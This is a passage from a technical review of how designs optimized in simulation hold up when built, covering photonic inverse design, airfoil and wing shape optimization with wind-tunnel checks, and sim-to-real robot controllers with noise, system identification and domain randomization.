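Chip makers usually print patterns by shining ultraviolet light through a mask, and diffraction blurs the small features. Khan, Hammood and colleagues (2024), in *Fabrication-Aware Inverse Design With Shape Optimization For Photonic Integrated Circuits*, tracked how this blurring affects an ordinary design search. At every step, they scored both the intended shape and the shape that a lithography model predicted would be printed. The intended shape's score kept improving, but the predicted shape's score stopped improving after the first few steps.

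They then optimized the score of the predicted shape instead. The gradient now includes one more factor, the effect of each design parameter on the printed outline. They tested this on a converter between two kinds of waveguide:

| Search | Simulated loss of the predicted shape (dB) | Measured loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.836 | 1.321 |
| With the lithography model | 0.111 | 0.611 |

Both devices lost about 0.5 dB more than predicted. Because the error was nearly the same for both, the predicted advantage of 0.73 dB nearly matched the measured advantage of 0.71 dB. With the more precise electron-beam process, the lithography model reduced the measured loss from 0.081 to 0.033 dB.

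Khan and colleagues computed the blurred shapes with the lithography model and wrote them with an electron beam, rather than printing the devices with ultraviolet light. The measurements therefore confirm the optical simulation of the blurred shapes but do not test the lithography model. That model is another simulator inside the search, and an optimizer could exploit its errors too.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *BOSON⁻¹*, put more of the process into the search and maximized the average score over variations in focus, etching and temperature. A difficulty is that the lithography model blurs the smallest features away, so the gradient with respect to them disappears and the search gets stuck. Their remedy is to maximize

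w × (score as made) + (1 − w) × (score as drawn),

and to raise the weight w gradually to 1. Early in the search, the score as drawn helps the optimizer escape from poor designs. By the end, only the score as made counts.

Yield studies estimate the fraction of chips that would perform well enough. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated five kinds of optimized device under ultraviolet lithography. Without correction, the yield was zero for all five. A three-way splitter designed to deliver 98% of the light across its three outputs delivered 28%. After a program adjusted the masks to compensate for blurring in the lithography, yields rose to between 85% and 100%. These numbers come from models of the process, so they depend on how accurate those models are.

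Symmetry can make a device tolerant of fabrication errors without a model of the process. In Letty and colleagues' simulations, the splitting ratio of a splitter with mirror-image arms varied about a seventh to a ninth as much as that of a coupler without that symmetry. A uniform error in etching, thickness or refractive index affects both arms equally, so the light still divides evenly.

### Optimizing on the device itself

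Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, avoid the gap between simulation and measurement by using a reprogrammable chip. A projector shines a pattern of light onto a slab of lithium niobate, changing its refractive index in roughly 10,000 places. In each round, they measure the chip's output, compare it with the target, and use a digital model only to work out how to change the pattern. An error in the model can send the search in a poor direction, but it cannot inflate the score, because the score is measured on the chip.

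Training the digital model took 500,000 measurements over about 43 hours. After that, each new function took 10 to 20 minutes. When the chip rearranged four beams, at most 0.2% of the light went to a wrong output (−27 dB). With eight beams, the worst crosstalk was 5% (−13 dB). It was 14% (−8.4 dB) when the chip separated wavelengths of 1310 and 1550 nanometres.

Simulations suggest that even a perfect device with the same length and range of refractive index would perform only a few decibels better. The index varies by at most 0.0017, whereas the indices of silicon and glass differ by about 2. The method therefore lacks much of the design freedom that makes etched devices so compact.

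A measured score can also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues recorded only the brightness of the output and divided it by the average power, so a pattern could scatter some of every input out of the chip without lowering its score. They say that their insertion-loss figures are lower bounds.

### What the published devices can show

Each of these papers reports a handful of chips, often from a single production run, and researchers rarely publish a device that does not work. In their 2019 foundry paper, Piggott and colleagues mention what they believed was the only earlier attempt to make such devices at a foundry. The measured performance of those earlier devices agreed poorly with the simulations because the finished structures differed significantly from the designs. The published chips show that optimized optical designs can transfer, but we cannot tell how often they do because we do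 not know how many similar attempts went unreported.

The published devices are also mostly small, with a few ports and broad bands of wavelengths. Zhao and colleagues note that the gap between simulation and reality grows with a device's size and the complexity of its function. They expect the gap to remain too large for conventional inverse design for many functions.

Collections of physics-engine anecdotes have the opposite bias, so comparing the two sets of published cases makes optics look safer relative to rigid-body simulation than it is.

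## Recomputation and wind-tunnel tests of optimized airfoils and wings

Aerodynamics falls between optics and rigid-body contact in how well optimized designs transfer from simulation. Engineers have compared aerodynamic solvers with experiments for decades, but airflow is nonlinear and the solvers have to approximate turbulence. Recomputing optimized airfoils (wing cross-sections) and wings on finer grids has mostly confirmed their low drag. The larger problems come from flight conditions the designer left out of the score and physics the solver doesn't model.

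### The equations and the turbulence model

The Euler equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a gas without viscosity. They can predict shocks, the abrupt jumps in pressure that form where air moving faster than sound slows down. But they cannot predict the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that friction slows along the surface.

The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity and describe turbulence too, but computing every eddy around a wing would take far too long for a design search. Engineers therefore average the equations over time. Write the velocity along the wing as U + u′ and the velocity away from it as V + v′, where the capitals are averages and the primes are fluctuations. For a steady average flow at constant density, the momentum equation along the wing becomes

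U ∂U/∂x + V ∂U/∂y = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂x + ν∇²U − ∂⟨u′u′⟩/∂x − ∂⟨u′v′⟩/∂y.

Here P is the average pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity divided by the density, and the angle brackets denote a time average. The Euler equations have no counterpart to the last three terms.

The last two terms remain because a product of fluctuations need not average to zero. Suppose slow air moves away from the wing half the time (u′ = −1, v′ = 1) and fast air moves toward it the other half (u′ = 1, v′ = −1). Both fluctuations average zero, but ⟨u′v′⟩ is −1. The averaged equations do not determine this number, so a turbulence model has to supply it. Most models treat the eddies as an extra viscosity νₜ and set

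−⟨u′v′⟩ = νₜ (∂U/∂y + ∂V/∂x).

The widely used Spalart–Allmaras model computes νₜ from one additional equation.

Adler, Gray and Martins (2022), in *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, describe the averaged equations as strongest when little or none of the flow separates (breaks away) from the surface. The standard versions also assume that the boundary layer is turbulent from the nose of the wing. On many wings it starts out laminar (smooth), with much less friction, and becomes turbulent further back, a change called transition. Where transition happens depends partly on the Reynolds number, which is speed times the wing's front-to-back length divided by ν. This number is a few hundred thousand for a model aircraft and 5 to 20 million for an airliner.

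The drag coefficient is the drag force divided by ½ × air density × speed² × wing area, and the lift coefficient is the lift force divided by the same quantity. A drag count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. An airliner's wing might have a drag of 200 counts, so one count would be 0.5% of the total.

### Solvers without shocks or transition

Adler and colleagues ran more than 500 airfoil optimizations to see how missing physics affects the result. They optimized airfoils in each of two solvers, XFOIL and ADflow, and then evaluated them in the other. XFOIL predicts transition but not shocks, while ADflow, which solves the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations with the Spalart–Allmaras model, predicts shocks but assumes a fully turbulent boundary layer.

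When the XFOIL designs were reevaluated with ADflow, they performed well up to about Mach 0.65, or 65% of the speed of sound, but strong shocks appeared at higher speeds. At Mach 0.8, the XFOIL design had more than four times the drag of the ADflow design, although XFOIL had predicted low drag for it. The optimizer had clearly exploited model-form error in XFOIL, which refining XFOIL's grid would not have revealed.

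ADflow's weakness instead caused the search to miss good designs. Laminar flow does not lower the drag that ADflow computes, so a search in ADflow does not favor shapes that delay transition. A search in XFOIL does, and at Mach 0.3 its airfoils had 20 to 25 counts less drag than those optimized in ADflow, as computed by XFOIL. However, XFOIL probably underestimates drag at high Reynolds numbers. Above about 10 million, optimizing with it produced very thick airfoils. Adler and colleagues expect the flow around these to separate in reality, causing drag that XFOIL does not capture.

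XFOIL also has a small discretization error. It divides the airfoil's surface into short panels, and its computed drag rises and dips slightly each time the point where the flow becomes turbulent crosses from one panel to the next. These variations are less than one drag count, too small to make a bad airfoil look good, but they create false local optima where a gradient search can stop. Two searches that started from the same shape, one at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and the other at 5, ended at different designs.

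The gap is larger for solvers that use only the Euler equations. Lyu, Kenway and Martins (2015) report in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* that wings optimized with these solvers tend to have a steep rise in pressure near the trailing edge. Real flow would separate there, but the Euler equations don't model a boundary layer, so the optimizer can use the steep rise without penalty.

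### Drela's bumps

An optimizer can also produce a poor airfoil when the solver is not at fault. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started from an airfoil he had designed by hand for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. His solver combined the Euler equations with a boundary-layer calculation that included transition. At the low speed of this aircraft, the laminar boundary layer separates from the wing, becomes turbulent and reattaches, enclosing a bubble of slow air. The mixing at reattachment causes drag.

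Drela first minimized the drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. With 40 free parameters, the search reduced drag there by a reported 13%. It did this by raising a bump under the bubble, which let the flow reattach with little mixing. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the flow separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble than the original airfoil had. At higher lift, transition moved ahead of the bump and drag rose quickly. Adding parameters narrowed the range of lift over which the new airfoil was better almost to nothing.

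The airfoil optimized at two lift coefficients developed two bumps, and the one optimized at six developed six. The six-point airfoil was slightly better than the original over part of the range, but its drag still rose between the sampled points. It also had hollows and a strongly curved trailing edge that would have been difficult to build into such a light wing.

Drela repeated the exercise on the RAE 2822, a standard test airfoil for transonic flight. In transonic flight, some of the air around the wing moves faster than sound although the aircraft does not. At Mach 0.74, the search reduced the drag coefficient from 0.0178 to 0.0112 by eliminating the shock, but drag increased considerably at lower Mach numbers and rose rapidly at higher ones. Scoring designs at four Mach numbers produced one that looked better than the original over the whole range, with a much gentler bump at each of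 the four shock positions.

Drela blames how the problem was posed, not the solver, and his results support this, because the same solver predicted the high drag when he ran it at other values of lift. A designer could therefore find this fault without a better solver or a wind tunnel. The bumps may still be more sensitive to prediction errors than the computed drag suggests. Each one only just reaches the separated layer, so a small error in the predicted position of the separation bubble could remove the drag reduction even at the sampled lift.

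Drela estimates that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of design parameters to keep the surface smooth. This reduces the advantage of the adjoint method, which handles extra parameters with almost no added computation but needs another simulation for every extra flight condition. Limiting the curvature of the surface takes less computation, but the designer then has to guess how much freedom the search needs.

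### Shock-free airfoils

*Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2017) traces the transonic form of this problem to theorems by Cathleen Morawetz. She proved that shock-free transonic flows around an airfoil are isolated when there is no viscosity, so changing the Mach number brings back a shock. Because shocks are the only source of drag in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, minimizing drag at one speed leads directly to these isolated cases.

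Poole and colleagues change the objective instead of adding more flight conditions. They maximize a measure of the aircraft's range,

M C_L / C_D,

where M is the Mach number and C_L and C_D are the lift and drag coefficients. The optimizer can choose the speed as well as the shape, but it has to keep M²C_L fixed so that the wing always supports the same weight. Flying slowly then requires a high lift coefficient, which makes shocks form at a lower speed, and flying fast strengthens them directly. Once the researchers also include the drag that a finite wing produces by generating lift, the best designs keep a shock and are less sensitive to changes in speed. This costs no more than optimizing at one condition.

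### Seven airfoils and two solutions

In 2013 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics set up a discussion group that published benchmark problems for aerodynamic optimizers. One problem was to minimize drag at Mach 0.85 under the Euler equations, starting from the symmetric NACA 0012 airfoil without making it thinner anywhere. In *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Destarac, Carrier and colleagues (2018) collected seven optimized airfoils from six organizations and recomputed them with one solver on the same family of grids, which ranged from about 65,000 cells to about a million.

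| Airfoil | Shape parameters at the end of the search | Drag on the coarsest grid (counts) | Drag on the finest grid (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NACA 0012 | – | 473.3 | 471.2 |
| 1 | 127 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 69.0 | 31.8 |
| 3 | 18 | 54.0 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 106.3 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 799 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| 6 | 31 | 84.9 | 44.7 |
| 7 | 96 | 52.3 | 27.9 |

The improvement is real under the Euler equations. Even the worst of the seven designs has less than a fifth of the original drag, although the teams used different solvers to find them.

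The table also shows that a grid test on the starting design can understate the grid error in the optimized designs. Refining the grid changed the drag of the original airfoil by only 2 counts, but it changed the drag of the optimized airfoils by 12 to 40 counts. Destarac and colleagues attribute most of this error to the blunt noses of the optimized shapes, where the pressure changes sharply and a coarse grid adds false drag.

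The error made these designs look worse than they are, so it did not cause their low scores. But it could still lead an optimizer to reject the better of two designs. On the coarsest grid, airfoil 3 beats airfoil 2 by 15 counts, while on the finest grid airfoil 2 is better by about 11 counts.

The designers of airfoil 2 had checked it with several solvers and found a drag of about 40 counts, but when Destarac and colleagues first recomputed it, they got about 90 on the finer grids. Both results were correct solutions of the discretized equations. In the 40-count solution, each side of the airfoil has one region of supersonic flow. In the 90-count solution, this region is split in two, and the additional shock adds drag.

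To find where the flow switches from one solution to the other, the researchers lowered the Mach number in tiny steps, starting each calculation from the previous result, and then raised it again. On the finest grid, airfoil 7 stayed in the low-drag state down to Mach 0.8494 and then jumped to the high-drag state. That is only 0.0006 below the design speed of Mach 0.85, a difference of about 0.2 metres per second at cruising altitude. When the Mach number was raised again, the airfoil did not return to the low-drag state until it had passed the design speed. Its computed drag at Mach 0.85 therefore depends on whether the simulation approaches that speed from above or below.

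Six of the seven airfoils have both a low-drag and a high-drag solution. The solution for the seventh, airfoil 5, changes smoothly with speed, but its drag is among the highest. Destarac and colleagues obtained the low-drag values in the table by starting each calculation slightly above the design speed. The teams' optimizers had also ended in the low-drag state, but a search could easily go wrong if the same shape can receive two different scores.

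A different solver gave similar behaviour for one of the airfoils, so the jump is probably not specific to one program. Simulations that include viscosity have also produced double solutions for other airfoils. Refining the grid doesn't remove the problem, so the designer has to vary the speed to find it.

### The Common Research Model wing

In a more realistic problem from the same set of benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues optimized the wing of NASA's Common Research Model, which resembles a modern airliner. They used the averaged equations with the Spalart–Allmaras model, and the adjoint method let them adjust 720 shape parameters. At a single cruise condition, the search removed the shock and cut drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts.

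Grid error explains almost none of this gain. On a coarse grid of 450,000 cells, the computed drag was about 12 counts too high for the original wing and about 14 too high for the optimized one. These errors largely cancelled, so the difference between the wings was 14.7 counts on the coarse grid and 17.1 on the finest grid, which had 231 million cells. A coarse simulation can therefore be useful for comparing designs even when its absolute error is nearly as large as the improvement. But designers can't count on the errors cancelling, because they differed greatly between airfoils in the previous benchmark.

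The result also depended little on where the search began. On the coarse grid, three searches that started from randomly distorted wings reached nearly the same shape, with drag within 0.1 count of one another. Lyu and colleagues conclude that drag varies with wing shape roughly like a bowl with a small, bumpy floor. Such a bowl has few isolated errors for a search to land on, but a smooth error could still shift the whole bowl.

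The 8.5% probably overstates what an aircraft would gain. The original designers had shaped the wing to work next to a fuselage, which the benchmark removes. The optimized wing is also very thin near the tip, so it would need a heavier structure. Requiring the wing to be at least as thick as the original raised the optimized drag by about 5 counts on the coarse grid.

Its leading edge was also unrealistically sharp over the outer part of the wing. This carried no penalty at the cruise condition, but the flow would tend to separate from such an edge at other angles. Lyu and colleagues call this a weakness in the problem formulation, as Drela did for his bumps. They then optimized the average drag over five conditions: the original cruise condition, lift 10% higher and lower, and Mach number 0.01 higher and lower. The new wing had a blunter leading edge and a weak shock at every condition.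 It had about 2 counts more drag at cruise but performed much better at other conditions. They note that improving the leading edge further would require including a low-speed condition.

### Changing the turbulence model

Refining the grid does not reduce the turbulence model's error. One way to gauge that error is to evaluate the same airfoil with several models. In *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty*, Jofre and Doostan (2021) used five, which all represent turbulence as extra viscosity but calculate that viscosity differently. They also varied the Reynolds number between 1 and 10 million.

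They first optimized an airfoil with the Spalart–Allmaras model at a Reynolds number of 5 million. Its drag was 96 counts under those conditions but averaged 180 over 100 random combinations of turbulence model and Reynolds number. They then ran searches that drew four random combinations at every step and followed the gradient averaged over them. Some searches also penalized variation in drag. The table gives the results over the same 100 combinations.

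| Design | Average drag (counts) | Standard deviation (counts) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one Reynolds number | 180 | 45 |
| Lowest average drag | 110 | 44 |
| Small penalty on variation | 120 | 20 |
| Large penalty on variation | 130 | 10 |

Minimizing the mean drag reduced it by about 40% but hardly changed the spread. Penalizing the variation reduced the spread to less than a quarter but added 20 counts to the mean drag. Each search took about four times as much computation as the single-condition one.

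The jump from 96 to 180 counts shows how strongly the first design relied on its particular settings, but we can't tell how much of the jump comes from the turbulence model, because Jofre and Doostan also changed the Reynolds number, which affects a real airfoil's drag too. They did not compare the designs with measurements either. The five models share a basis, so an error common to all of them would not show up in the spread between them. Equal weighting is convenient, but the average of five models isn't necessarily closer to reality than the best one.

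### Wind-tunnel tests

Developers of aerodynamic optimizers often compare their solver with wind-tunnel measurements of an existing airfoil before they start a search. *An Implicit Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization across all Mach Number Regimes* (2026) reports that the computed pressures almost matched the measurements on the lower surface, but the strength and position of the shock on the upper surface were slightly off. The paper suggests the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model as a possible cause. Such a comparison gives only limited support to a transonic optimization, because most of the improvement comes from changing the flow around the shock, where the solver was least accurate.

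Testing the optimized shape itself provides stronger evidence, but its value depends on how free the search was. The NASA presentation *Aerodynamic Design Optimization for Natural Laminar Flow Airfoils* (2024) lists the CRM-NLF, a laminar-flow version of the Common Research Model, as a successful design of a transonic tunnel model. It came from a knowledge-based inverse method, in which an engineer specifies a desirable pressure distribution and a program looks for a shape that produces it. The engineer's experience excludes many odd shapes that a free search might try, so this success is weak evidence of what an unrestricted optimizer would have found.

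A tunnel test is also more informative when it measures more than total drag, since errors in the predicted flow can cancel in the total. *Transonic wind-tunnel testing of a slotted, natural-laminar-flow wing* describes a test in NASA's 11-foot transonic tunnel that recorded the forces on the wing, the pressures on both of its parts and where the flow became turbulent. Measurements like these can show whether a wing has low drag for the reason the solver predicted.

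Car designers have used wind tunnels to check changes suggested by the adjoint method. Blacha, Gregersen and colleagues (2016), in *Application of the Adjoint Method for Vehicle Aerodynamic Optimization*, simulated the unsteady flow around a car, averaged it over time and computed maps of how each part of the surface affects drag. They then tested the changes these maps suggested in further simulations and in a wind tunnel at one-quarter scale. The adjoint calculation treated the turbulence as frozen, ignoring how a change of shape would alter the eddies. This can point the designer toward the wrong part of the car, but it cannot bias the drag measured in the tunnel. The tunnel tests are limited by their small scale, because at the same wind speed the model has only a quarter of the full-size car's Reynolds number.

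The most detailed comparison of predicted and measured drag comes from Lutz, Würz and Wagner at Stuttgart. In *Numerical Optimization and Wind-Tunnel Testing of Low Reynolds-Number Airfoils*, their optimizer combined a genetic algorithm with gradient search and had no limits on thickness or other geometry. To test so many shapes, they used a fast solver with a very simple model of the separation bubble.

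The search found an unusual shape for which the computed air speed on the upper surface dipped just ahead of the main rise in pressure. This dip made the flow separate and then reattach at the ideal place. The bubble model calculated the added drag only from conditions at the two ends of the bubble, so conditions inside the dip had no direct effect on the score. Lutz and colleagues suspected that this simplification might explain the shape. Before building the airfoil, they smoothed out the dip and planned to use a strip of bumpy tape to trigger turbulence instead.

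At a Reynolds number of 300,000, the modified airfoil's measured drag was low over the intended range of lift and agreed reasonably well with the prediction. Two conditions favoured this agreement. The tape fixed the position of transition, which is otherwise one of the hardest things to predict at these speeds, and the researchers had already calibrated their transition model in the same tunnel with a specially built airfoil. They never measured the original valley, so the test does not show whether it would have worked.

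They also tested the RG 15, a model glider airfoil designed by hand for somewhat different conditions. They expected it to perform worse than the optimized airfoil over the range of lift used in the optimization, but its average drag there was almost identical. The RG 15 had lower minimum drag, and the optimized airfoil was better only near the upper end of the range. The prediction had been fairly accurate, but the optimization had not improved on an existing design.

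Lutz and colleagues mainly blame weaknesses in their aerodynamic model, although smoothing the valley also raised the predicted minimum drag. The RG 15 has long, shallow bubbles, and the simple model may have underestimated the performance of such airfoils. If so, this is a rare case in which such an error was noticed, and only because someone had already built the RG 15.

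## Trials of robots optimized in simulation and then built

According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), nearly all modern research on legged walking starts by training the controller in a simulator. A stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions to learn, which would take months of continuous running on a real robot. Many of these controllers then work on hardware, so a design can transfer despite the simulator's errors in contact and friction.

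### Soft crawling robots

In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022) optimized a robot's body and gait together. Each robot is a disk with three to six inflatable silicone legs, which can go in any of eight positions and connect to any of three pressure regulators. This allows 6,972 designs. They used reinforcement learning to train one controller for all of them, gradually concentrating on the designs that crawled furthest in 20 seconds. The controller sets the pressures without sensor feedback, so it can't correct for the simulator's errors as the robot moves.

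The researchers built the five best designs without retuning them and ran each one five times. All five moved forward. Four beat a four-legged robot that experts had designed, with the best going 2.3 times as far, and the remaining one did about as well as the experts' robot. Allowing for variation between runs, the best and fourth-best designs came within 1 centimetre of their simulated distances, while the other three fell clearly short.

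Friction explains most of that shortfall. In these gaits the back legs inflate first, and the front legs have to grip the floor to keep the robot from sliding backward. The simulated front legs hardly slipped, but the real ones slid back a little at every step. Schaff and colleagues conclude that stick-slip, the switching between gripping and sliding, caused the largest errors. The simulated legs bent much like the real ones, so elasticity transferred better than friction.

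However, the simulator was an imperfect test of both kinds of physics. To keep the simulation stable, the researchers made the simulated robot 2.5 times as heavy as the real one. The added weight raised the friction limit relative to the elastic forces, which may partly explain why the front legs slipped too little. The researchers also chose the friction coefficient to roughly reproduce the stick-slip motion of the experts' robot.

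Even so, the simulator underestimated how far the experts' robot would crawl. An optimizer would not have selected that design. As with the RG 15 airfoil, we know about the error only because someone built the design anyway.

### A gripper from 56,000 simulated grasps

In *A Tendon-driven Robot Gripper with Passively Switchable Underactuated Surface*, Ko (2020) optimized eight dimensions and spring settings of a two-fingered gripper. The search simulated 56,000 grasps of seven simple shapes in PyBullet, the engine that had made very large errors on rolling objects before tuning. After each grasp, the program pushed the object in random directions with growing force until it fell, so a grasp that depended on one exact balance of forces would score badly.

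The finished gripper picked up a rubber sheet 3 millimetres thick, a softcover book and a cylinder. A hardcover notebook slipped until Ko changed the arm's motion to grip it at half force first. The simulator left out friction in the tendon that closes the fingers. Ko suggests that this omission did little harm because the fingers adapt to the object and because performance depends mostly on the ratios between the dimensions. The design works, but Ko did not build a version with other dimensions for comparison, so the trial does not show whether the search improved it.

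### Walking and handling objects

Most other trials optimize only a controller, for a robot that already exists. In *AGILE* (2026), humanoid robots performed all five of their tasks on hardware, including standing up and dancing. The researchers had no motion-capture system, so they could judge this only by watching. In *UEREBot* (2026), a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while dodging fast-moving obstacles. Its success rates on three measures over 200 real trials were 75%, 70% and 64%, all lower than in simulation. The researchers attribute the drop partly to noisy sensing and partly to terrain and contact more complex than in simulation.

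Several recent projects on handling objects report success rates both in simulation and on real robots. The robot arm in *SimRetract* (2026) takes over a surgical retractor from a surgeon. *Zero-HLM* (2026) covers humanoids that walk and handle objects, while *DEXTERA* (2026) and *DexSim2Real* (2026) cover tasks that need more dexterity.

| Task and training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
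|---|---|---|
| *SimRetract*, full system | 94% | 90% |
| Same, without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% |
| *Zero-HLM*, trained on simulated data | 39% | 35% |
| Same task, trained on real data | 31% | 40% |
| *DEXTERA*, simulated data only, average of three policies | 62% | 29% |
| Same, simulated and real data | 67% | 62% |
| *DexSim2Real*, stacking, plain randomization | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Same, full method | 93.1% | 85.7% |

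The largest gap in the table has more to do with images than with contact. Removing the instrument mask, which marks the retractor in the camera image, lowered performance by 6 percentage points in simulation but 68 on the robot. The contact physics was the same in both versions, so the simulated images must have differed from real ones in a way that affected performance. Vision may also explain much of the gap in *DEXTERA*. When real robots replayed motions without choosing them from camera images, 343 of 390 attempts succeeded.

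Simulated scores can also rank policies in the wrong order. In *Zero-HLM*, the policy trained on simulated data did better in simulation, and the one trained on real data did better on the robot. The 5-point difference on the robot could be chance, but we would expect this reversal if training had fitted the first policy to the simulator's peculiarities.

A robot can still fail often when its success rates in simulation and in real trials match closely. The best policy in *AffordSim* (2026) succeeded in only 25% of real trials, averaged over four tasks with ten trials each. The paper reports that the policies ranked in the same order in simulation and that the same tasks were hard there, so the difficulty of the tasks probably caused most of the failures.

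These rates are weaker evidence about exploits than they seem, because the policies in *SimRetract*, *Zero-HLM* and *DEXTERA* learn by copying demonstrations, not by searching for a high simulated score, and so have little opportunity to discover an engine's errors. Controllers for legged robots are a better test because they usually come from reinforcement learning, which does search for a high score. But their developers often repair exploits and other failures before reporting results. In *AGILE*, early policies failed on hardware because the simulated motors and contacts were inaccurate and because the policies commanded motions that real motors could not follow. The researchers fixed these failures by randomizing the simulator and penalizing aggressive motions.

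The samples are small too. The 90% for the retractor comes from 50 trials, so the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. Success rates also don't distinguish clumsy successes from clean ones, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness. Researchers also choose tasks they expect their robots to manage. Like the published optical chips, these trials show that optimized designs can transfer, but not how often they do.

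### Noise that hides the simulator's details

One of the oldest ways to make transfer more likely is to add noise to the simulator. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 centimetres across. Their simulator had no noise, the noise they had measured on the robot, or twice that amount. After 30 runs, they rated how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation, from 0 to 10.

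| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller evolved in simulation without noise scored well by turning exactly 90 degrees each time and circling the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path and hit objects on the side where its controller did not use the sensors. Too much simulated noise allowed a different exploit. One light-seeking controller moved the robot forward only when noise raised two sensors' readings at the same time. The real robot had less noise, so it mostly jittered from side to side.

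The ratings are subjective and each average covers only five runs, but the two failures show why constant noise is not enough. A controller can come to depend on noise that is the same in every trial.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, varied the simulator between trials. The designer lists the few interactions that the task needs, models them roughly, and varies them slightly from trial to trial. The rest of the simulator is arbitrary detail, which the designer varies so widely that no controller can rely on it and still score well in every trial.

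Jakobi's Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a lamp shone from, and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. The simulated sensors facing that wall gave high readings in some trials and low or random readings in others, so only a controller that ignored those sensors could succeed consistently.

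The simulator had about 300 lines of code and simulated 17 months of robot time in four hours. One of the evolved controllers succeeded in all 60 trials on a real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Sixty successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Jakobi counted a trial as a success if the robot did the task, even if it behaved differently than in simulation.

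The method works only if the designer finds all the arbitrary details, which Jakobi admits can be hard to spot. It also fails if the varied versions of a detail still have something in common that a controller can use. If the details vary too much, reliable controllers may never evolve.

### Searching where the simulator is right

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) leave the simulator unchanged and learn which controllers it simulates accurately. They run a few controllers on the real robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. They then fit a transferability function to predict how well the simulation of an untested controller would match reality. The search favours controllers with both a high simulated score and high predicted transferability. When a controller that exploits a simulator error fails on the robot, similar controllers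 get lower predicted transferability and lose their advantage. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, applied the approach to walking on a DARwIn-OP humanoid.

The transferability function is a model fitted to a few tests, so a search could find controllers whose transferability it overestimates. Testing promising controllers on the robot during the search limits this risk. The approach also avoids controllers that behave differently in simulation and reality, even when the robot does better than predicted. It would have given the experts' crawler a low transferability, although that robot worked better than its simulation.

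### System identification

System identification, which means measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match, reduces the simulator's errors and so leaves less to exploit. Schaff and colleagues inflated a single real leg to a series of pressures, found the pressures that bent the simulated leg equally far, and fitted a straight line to the pairs. They used this line to convert every pressure command, and report that doing so greatly improved transfer.

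In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich hung a legged robot in the air and made its joints swing at frequencies rising from 0.1 to 2 cycles a second. They compared each joint's position and speed with the simulation's throughout. Because the feet touch nothing, errors in the contact model can't distort the comparison, but it also doesn't test friction under the feet. The crawlers' calibration had the same limit, since it corrected how a leg bends but not how it slips.

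Fitting a simulator to data from the whole task would include contact, but the fitted values may then compensate for faults elsewhere in the model, as the friction coefficients did for the tossed cube. A search that uses only one set of fitted values can also exploit any remaining error in them.

### Domain randomization

Instead of relying on one set of values, domain randomization draws the engine's parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength, from a range and optimizes the average score over many draws. An exploit then pays only if it works in enough of the sampled engines. Suppose it gains 10 units in one of 20 engines and loses 1 unit in each of the other 19. Its average score is

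(10 − 19)/20 = −0.45,

so the search rejects it, although a search in the one flawed engine would have seen a gain of 10. If the exploit works in two of the 20 engines, the average rises to (20 − 18)/20 = 0.1, and the search accepts it.

The number of sampled engines therefore matters. Suppose the exploit works in 5% of the engines in the range, so its true average is −0.45. A fixed sample of 20 engines will include two or more flawed ones 26% of the time, which is enough to make the exploit's average positive. With 200 engines, the chance of a positive average is below 1%. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting overestimate simulation optimization bias. It is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the error comes from which engines were sampled.

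The choice of randomization ranges also matters. In *DexSim2Real*, plain randomization left a gap of 22 percentage points between simulated and real success at picking up and placing objects. An automatic method of setting the ranges reduced the gap to 16 points, and the paper's own method, in which a large pretrained model guides the randomization, reduced it to 4.5. That method also adds other sensors, so the ranges may not explain the whole improvement. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proposes choosing the ranges by how well the resulting policies perform on the real robot.

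### Errors that every sample shares

Randomizing parameters does not remove an error that every sampled engine shares. If all 20 engines use the same wrong contact law and the exploit gains 10 units in each, its average gain is still 10, the same as without randomization. MuJoCo's hovering error is a real example, because randomizing the friction coefficient changes the gap under a sliding body but never closes it. Randomizing mass would hardly have helped with the launched can either, since PhysX launched a much heavier can almost as often.

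The same limit applies to theoretical guarantees. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for a finite or suitably smooth family of simulators, the average loss per step from training on random members shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. This guarantee applies to a real robot only if the robot behaves like some member of the family. If all the simulators use the wrong contact law, varying their friction coefficients won't correct it.

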